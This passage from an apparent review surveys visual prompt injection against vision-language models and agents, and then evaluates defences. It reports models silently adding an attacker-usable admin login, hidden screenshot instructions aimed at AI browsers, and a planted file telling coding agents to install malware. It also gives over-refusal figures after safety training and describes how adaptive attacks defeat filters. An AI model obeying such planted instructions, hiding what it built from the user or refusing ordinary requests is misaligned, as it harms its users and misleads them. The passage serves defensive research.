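The other demonstration, InkJect, comes from the security company DeepKeep. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 followed near-invisible instructions in images. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page and pointed the model to a public project that contained such an image. The model also built a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use, and did not mention it to the developer.

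DeepKeep disclosed the problem to both companies. Davison reports no reply from either and gives no success rates, saying only that they varied between models. DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, says that the models would have flagged and refused the same instruction as text. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests, which succeeded much less often on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when rendered as images. Both could be true, because refusal training targets harmful requests and adding a login page is an ordinary programming job. Altevet's comparison is unverified without success rates for the typed and rendered versions, and DeepKeep sells protection against the problem he describes.

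### Agents that read screens

A browser agent can encounter planted text on any page it visits, and it often acts with the user's logins. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses a report by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, about Perplexity's browser Comet and other AI browsers. The team found that a screenshot could contain instructions that the user could not see. Brave warns that if the user is signed in to a bank or email account, even asking for a summary of a forum post could lead to stolen money or data. Brave competes with these products, but the weakness it describes follows from how they work. The model receives the user's request and the page in one context, and the page's author controls much of that context.

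*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) introduces a test set of 300 generated pictures with instructions hidden in finely detailed scenes, such as foliage. Earlier experiments found that models read such hidden shapes far better once a picture had been shrunk. A web agent that shrinks its screenshots could therefore read a message that its user overlooks at full size. The researchers fixed the 300 pictures before sending any of them to a target model, so they could not raise the measured success rate by keeping only the pictures that worked.

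The 300 cases combine 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene, so they are not independent. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 2.9 points if they were independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the instruction, the effective sample would be 30 cases and the standard error 9.1 points.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) instead adapts each injected image to the target model. Adaptive tests normally give a higher attack success rate than a fixed set of images and are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but a fixed set is better for comparing versions of an agent. A developer's figure for its own screen-reading agent is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which kind of test it used.

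### Text in medical images

In medicine, planted text could cause a model to overlook or misreport a disease. Clusmann and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core in a 2025 Nature Communications paper. According to a secondary account, Intelligibberish's *Images That Hijack AI* (2026), instructions too faint for people to easily notice led all four models to give harmful output.

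A rule that models should ignore writing is hard to apply to medical images, because scans and X-rays routinely carry text such as left or right markers, dates and measurements. A model that ignores this text may confuse one side of the body with the other. A hospital would have to teach its model to tell labels from instructions.

If a model overlooks a tumour in an image with planted text, it may have followed the text or simply missed the tumour, and the only way to tell is to test the same image without the text. This comparison is important because in Shin's tests, models asked about one feature of a medical image often left out something else that was plainly visible. The four models that Clusmann and colleagues tested are general-purpose systems from 2024. Their susceptibility is a good reason to test medical products, but those products may show the model only images from the hospital's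 own scanners. An attacker would then need access to the hospital's systems, and could use that access to do damage in simpler ways.

### Evidence of real misuse

Researchers made every image attack described above. The nearest thing to a real incident involves a text file. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the company Forever Security found a planted file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer in October 2026. The file contained instructions for AI coding agents to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it could not determine how the file got there. The file was evidently meant to hijack coding agents, but it is unknown whether this customer was the intended victim.

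This case should not count as evidence of visual prompt injection, because hidden text in a file or an email reaches the model as ordinary text tokens, even if it is invisible on the screen. A program can search for that text directly, and the attack can also work on a model with no vision encoder. A text filter will miss words in an image unless another program transcribes them first.

The text-file case suggests that attackers might not bother with images when plain text works, since a picture takes extra effort and gains them little unless a filter already checks the text. In Forever Security's own tests, similar text files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, although Claude Code had refused the instructions in the Ghostcommit picture. This may be because the text files asked it to install a package, which is a routine part of programming, while the picture asked it to copy out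 secret credentials.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company investigating a leak can see which files its agent changed, but may not think to look for a faint sentence in an image the agent opened a week earlier. It is more plausible that nobody has tried this on robots, because few machines in public places use a vision-language model to make decisions, and an attacker has to put up a sign where people can read it too.

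## Trials of defences and their costs

Developers can defend against these attacks at four points: the image before it reaches the model, the prompt, the model itself, and the finished answer. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) sorted 15 published defences in much this way. Some greatly reduced harmful answers but made the models less helpful, while others kept the models helpful but left weaknesses. Attack success rate alone does not measure this loss of helpfulness, since a model that refuses every request has a rate of zero.

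### Editing text in the image

Blurring all the text in a picture protects a classifier from misleading labels, but a model that has to read signs and receipts needs a more selective defence. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) first tested which changes to a misleading word make it harmless. Two open models averaged 57% accuracy on 600 attacked pictures with the words untouched. Changing how the words looked, such as by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy to 65%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on clean pictures. In a further test, replacement words did the least harm when they were unrelated to the question.

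QuISE can be used without knowing whether a picture contains an attack. The vision-language model lists the text it can read, a separate detector locates that text, and the model selects the text that might influence its answer. An image editor then makes two copies of the picture, replacing the selected text with different words that the model has classified as irrelevant to both the question and the scene. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

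The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The prompt in the third column is an instruction to inspect suspicious text before answering. The last two columns give the share of errors caused by the attack that QuISE corrected and the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
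| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

More than half of the 8,558 test pictures come from one benchmark, in which a vision-language model wrote the misleading text. On that benchmark, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17% to 64%. Qwen2.5-VL was already 90% accurate on SCAM's handwritten notes, and QuISE raised this to 99%.

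On clean pictures, the cost depends on the question. Three open models answered about 3,000 recognition questions each, and QuISE didn't make a single right answer wrong. But when Lu and colleagues asked questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its normal score. They also compared rules for accepting an edited answer:

| Rule | Accuracy under attack | Share of reading score kept |
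|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.8 | 100 |
| One edited copy | 79.4 | 40.5 |
| Two copies must agree (QuISE) | 78.0 | 80.5 |
| Two of three copies must agree | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| All three copies must agree | 77.4 | 83.2 |

If the model has lost the text it needs, it should answer the two copies differently, and QuISE would then fall back on the original picture. This rule presumably fails when the model makes the same wrong guess twice. The reading tests also contained no misleading text, so they don't cover cases where the question is about one sign and an attacker has added another. An edited picture takes about six calls to the model instead of one, going by the steps the paper describes.

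### Extracting the text

A text-extraction filter transcribes the words in an image and blocks the request if it finds harmful content in the transcript. This should catch a harmful request written plainly in the image. It can't catch a harmful scene without words, and it may miss a request that the attacker has split into innocent-looking parts.

Planted instructions often contain nothing harmful, so they need a different check. *Repeat-After-Me* tested several defences against images that made a model call a tool the attacker chose. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

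| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Image shrunk to half size and enlarged again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt to call tools only when the user asks | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Transcript with suspected instructions removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Same transcript, with a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
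| Full transcript between two warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

No defence worked well on all three models. Adding a warning helped in every case, but cleaning the transcript had a limited effect, probably because the model still received the original image. The comparison covers only attack success, not how often a warning would stop a model from using legitimate text on a form or how much small print shrinking the image would make unreadable.

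Transcribing an image can also make an instruction planted in it more effective. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents and gave the documents to models as either text or page images. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed commands to add a marker or change the answer's format in 71% of cases when given the original text, 1% when given page images, and 42% when given transcripts of those images. A system that passes transcripts to the model should therefore mark them clearly as untrusted.

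Those results suggest that turning untrusted documents into images could be a defence. This lowered the success rate of commands to add a marker from 78% to 0% on GPT-5-nano, but only from 94% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Qwen3-VL-8B still followed 78% of commands to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase. On the documents' original questions, all six models kept at least 93% of the score they got with text. When a question required combining two passages, Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 62%, though three other models lost nothing.

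### Rewriting the prompt

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, changed both the image and the prompt. DiffPure, the noise-removal defence described earlier, cleans the picture. A language model rewrites the typed request in more detail without changing its meaning. Finally, a small language model adds a suffix that should help the target model recognise harm. The researchers trained the suffix model to maximise

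E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R(y) is 1 if a judge finds the answer y harmless and 0 otherwise, π and π₀ are the suffix model's output probabilities during and before training, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The BlueSuffix defence cut the success rate of an attack that alters pixels and rewrites the typed request from 61.0% to 4.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and from about 41% to below 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On 500 harmless prompts, the share that LLaVA answered properly fell from 81.6% to 78.0%. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.5 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than eight points.

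BlueSuffix is less suited to requests rendered as text in an image. Its noise removal targets pixel patterns and probably leaves large letters legible. Its rewriter and suffix model work from the typed text, which is neutral in attacks such as FigStep and CS-DJ.

### Changing the model

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful combinations of images and text. VLGuard, a widely used training set, contains both safe and unsafe examples. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard cut the success rate of one pixel-based attack from 57.5% to 10%, but that of another only from 75% to 57%.

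Safety training can increase over-refusal much more than it reduces accuracy. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests to locate things in pictures. Refusal of such requests rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on one of the two test sets, while refusal of harmless requests on MOSSBench, a separate test of over-refusal, rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The paper also cites results by Rong and colleagues for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 21% of MOSSBench's harmless requests before safety training, 64% after training with a method called Think-in-Safety, and 95% after training on VLGuard. A drop in attack success after VLGuard training may therefore occur largely because the model refuses more readily.

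Waseda and colleagues' mixed training, described earlier, covers misleading labels but not harmful requests. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced MIS, a multi-image dataset with 4,000 training examples. Its test examples pair a neutral typed question with two images that suggest something harmful only in combination, such as a camera and a bedroom.

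This training did not carry over to everyday conversations with several pictures. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 conversations in which something earlier makes an ordinary request risky. In one, a chopping board touches raw chicken, and the user later wants to cut vegetables on it. Qwen3-VL-8B handled the risk properly in 2.9% of conversations, compared with 1.2% after training on MIS, 1.9% after VLGuard and 7.9% after Think-in-Safety. VLGuard also lowered the share of helpful answers from 3.9% to 0.3%. Most of these differences amount to a few conversations, and none of the users was an attacker. Still, training a model to refuse harmful pairs of images evidently doesn't teach it to notice danger across images in general. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored above 92%, so the task is feasible.

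Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the encoder, while Huynh and colleagues trained for consistent answers. Both approaches protect answers about pictures but do not directly address refusal. Hiding the image tokens that cover a planted command seems to come too late. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking all attention to the command's position eliminated obedience to typed commands. In page images, it lowered the success rate only from 53% to 47% for commands to add a marker and from 79% to 76% for commands to change the format. The vision encoder had already spread the command to other tokens on the page, and only blocking the whole page stopped it.

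Other defences monitor the model while it runs. HiddenDetect, included in Jia and colleagues' collection, compares the model's internal vectors with a direction associated with refusal and flags requests that score high. A blank image alone can move a similar signal in some models, so a threshold chosen on text-only requests might flag too many harmless requests that include images.

### Checking and rewriting the answer

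Checking the model's answer has the advantage of not depending on whether the request arrived as text, pixels or a scene. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) combines this check with one on the image. CLIP first measures the cosine similarity between the image and a written list of unsafe categories. The model then answers as usual, and a reward model scores the answer for quality and safety. ETA intervenes only if the similarity is at least 0.16 and the answer's score is at most 0.06.

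When both checks flag a problem, the model starts again with a fixed opening that tends to trigger cautious behaviour. It writes five candidates for each following sentence and keeps the one with the highest value of

Sᵢ = (1/i) · max[cos(image, sentence i), 0] + r(answer so far),

where i is the sentence's position and r is the reward model's score. The similarity term favours sentences about the picture, so that the result is more useful than a standard refusal.

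On LLaVA-1.5 7B, ETA lowered the rate of unsafe answers to FigStep from 58.6% to 7.8%. On the 13B version, it lowered the rate from 61.6% to 22.6%, while an older defence lowered it to 15.0%. Accuracy on TextVQA fell by 0.05 points. Answers on two ordinary benchmarks took 0.05 to 0.14 seconds longer on average, but the added computation is much greater for an answer that needs rewriting.

The image check may be less reliable than these results imply. Ding and colleagues demonstrated it on 100 harmful images from MM-SafetyBench and 100 ordinary photographs. Many MM-SafetyBench images are generated scenes or contain written words, so CLIP may have separated them from the photographs partly by style. Harmless images of text would be a better test.

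### Three defences on the same 50 requests

Liao and colleagues tested three defences on Qwen2.5-VL, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench: text extraction combined with a harmful-content check, BlueSuffix, and ETA. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | FigStep | CS-DJ | VERA-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 62 | 80 |
| Text extraction | 8 | 50 | 70 |
| BlueSuffix | 12 | 58 | 72 |
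| ETA | 14 | 14 | 22 |

Text extraction removed more than half of FigStep's successes but only an eighth of VERA-V's. This is plausible, because FigStep writes the request out while VERA-V puts part of the meaning into a generated scene. With 50 requests, though, the evidence for either drop is weak. For VERA-V, treating the two conditions as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.70 × 0.30/50) = 0.086,

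so the drop of 10 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. FigStep's drop of 13 points is about 1.9, and VERA-V's drop of 8 points under BlueSuffix is about 0.9.

ETA weakened the two stronger attacks by far more than chance would explain. VERA-V's success fell by 58 points, or about seven standard errors, and CS-DJ's fell by 48. Liao and colleagues conclude that VERA-V remains the strongest attack under every defence, but under ETA it leads CS-DJ by only 8 points, about one standard error.

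VERA-V's designers ran this test themselves, and their attack would look stronger if they had set up a defence badly. Ruqi Zhang, the paper's senior author, also co-wrote ETA, so the team probably knew that defence best. An independent rerun would show whether the setup affected the results. The test also included no harmless requests, so it can't show which defence best balances safety and usefulness.

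### Attackers who adapt

Most of these trials test defences against attacks that were prepared without them. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. They tested 12 defences for language models, and none withstood a strong attacker who adapted to it. Human testers broke the defences in every scenario they tried, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Those defences protect text models, but there is little reason to expect image defences to do better.

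*Repeat-After-Me* measured how much adapting an attack to the target model raises its success rate. Its best ready-made injections succeeded 6% of the time on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while injections revised according to the model's answers succeeded 47% of the time. It also attacked a simulated agent whose prompt warned against planted instructions. An adapted typed message alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A typed message with an adapted image succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defences in the earlier table were not tested against this kind of adaptation, so the attack success rates listed there probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

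When Liu and colleagues let an attacker try up to eight prepared commands per document, page images lost most of their benefit as a defence for Qwen3-VL-8B. For commands to add text, the gap between typed and rendered versions shrank from 37 points to 3. GPT-5-nano still benefited from page images.

In BlueSuffix's own adaptive test, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. The attacker in that test knew the defence but reused the same attack method on the cleaned inputs. In a stronger test, the attacker would search for requests that keep their harmful meaning after rewriting, or move them into the image. ETA has a more obvious weakness because it acts only when both checks flag a problem. An attacker who makes the image look harmless to CLIP can avoid the rewriting, however harmful the answer is.

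### One malicious image in 10,000

Suppose that a service receives one malicious image for every 9,999 harmless ones, and that a filter catches 90% of malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million images, 100 are malicious and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 images. The number of harmless images flagged for each malicious one caught is

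f(1 − m) / (cm) = (0.01 × 0.9999) / (0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 111,

where m is the share of malicious images, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate. If the service blocks everything the filter flags, more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

The false-flag rate would have to fall to 0.009% to give one false flag for each attack caught. To show that the rate is that low, the developer would need to run the filter on more than 33,000 independent harmless images without one mistake, because the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n images with no mistakes is about 3/n.

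Requiring two checks to agree, as ETA does, can reduce false flags. If both checks had the rates above and made independent errors, there would be about 1.2 false flags for each malicious image caught, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of malicious images. Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller. A false flag also does less harm if the system cautiously rewrites the answer instead of blocking it.

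The example assumes one attempt per attacker. If an attacker can retry and the filter's errors are independent, a filter that catches 90% of attempts misses at least one of 20 about 88% of the time. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore help more than a small improvement in the filter.

### A test set for defences

A useful test set would send the same harmful and harmless requests in five forms. Each comparison in the table changes one thing.

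| Form | How the request arrives | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Typed | – | Normal refusal rates |
| Blank image | Typed | Text only | Effect of adding an image |
| Ordinary photograph | Typed | Blank image | Effect of irrelevant content |
| Rendered text | Written in the image | Blank image | Effect of moving the words |
| Distractors | Written in the image, among irrelevant photographs | Rendered text | Effect of clutter on a request the model must read |

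The rendered-text images should have empty space where the distractors would go, so that the letters stay the same size. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in wording and layout. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, uses harmless look-alikes of attack images to measure false refusals. Testers should also ask the model to transcribe each rendered request, so they can tell refusals from failures to read.

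About 400 requests of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two forms, even without pairing the results. That makes 4,000 inputs, or 8,000 answers when each is run with the defence on and off. From these, testers can calculate d′ and the refusal threshold for each form to tell whether a defence recognises harm better or just refuses more. They should use a separate set of harmless questions about signs, forms and charts to measure any loss of reading ability. An attacker who knows the defence should get a fixed number of attempts at each harmful request, and testers should report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts.
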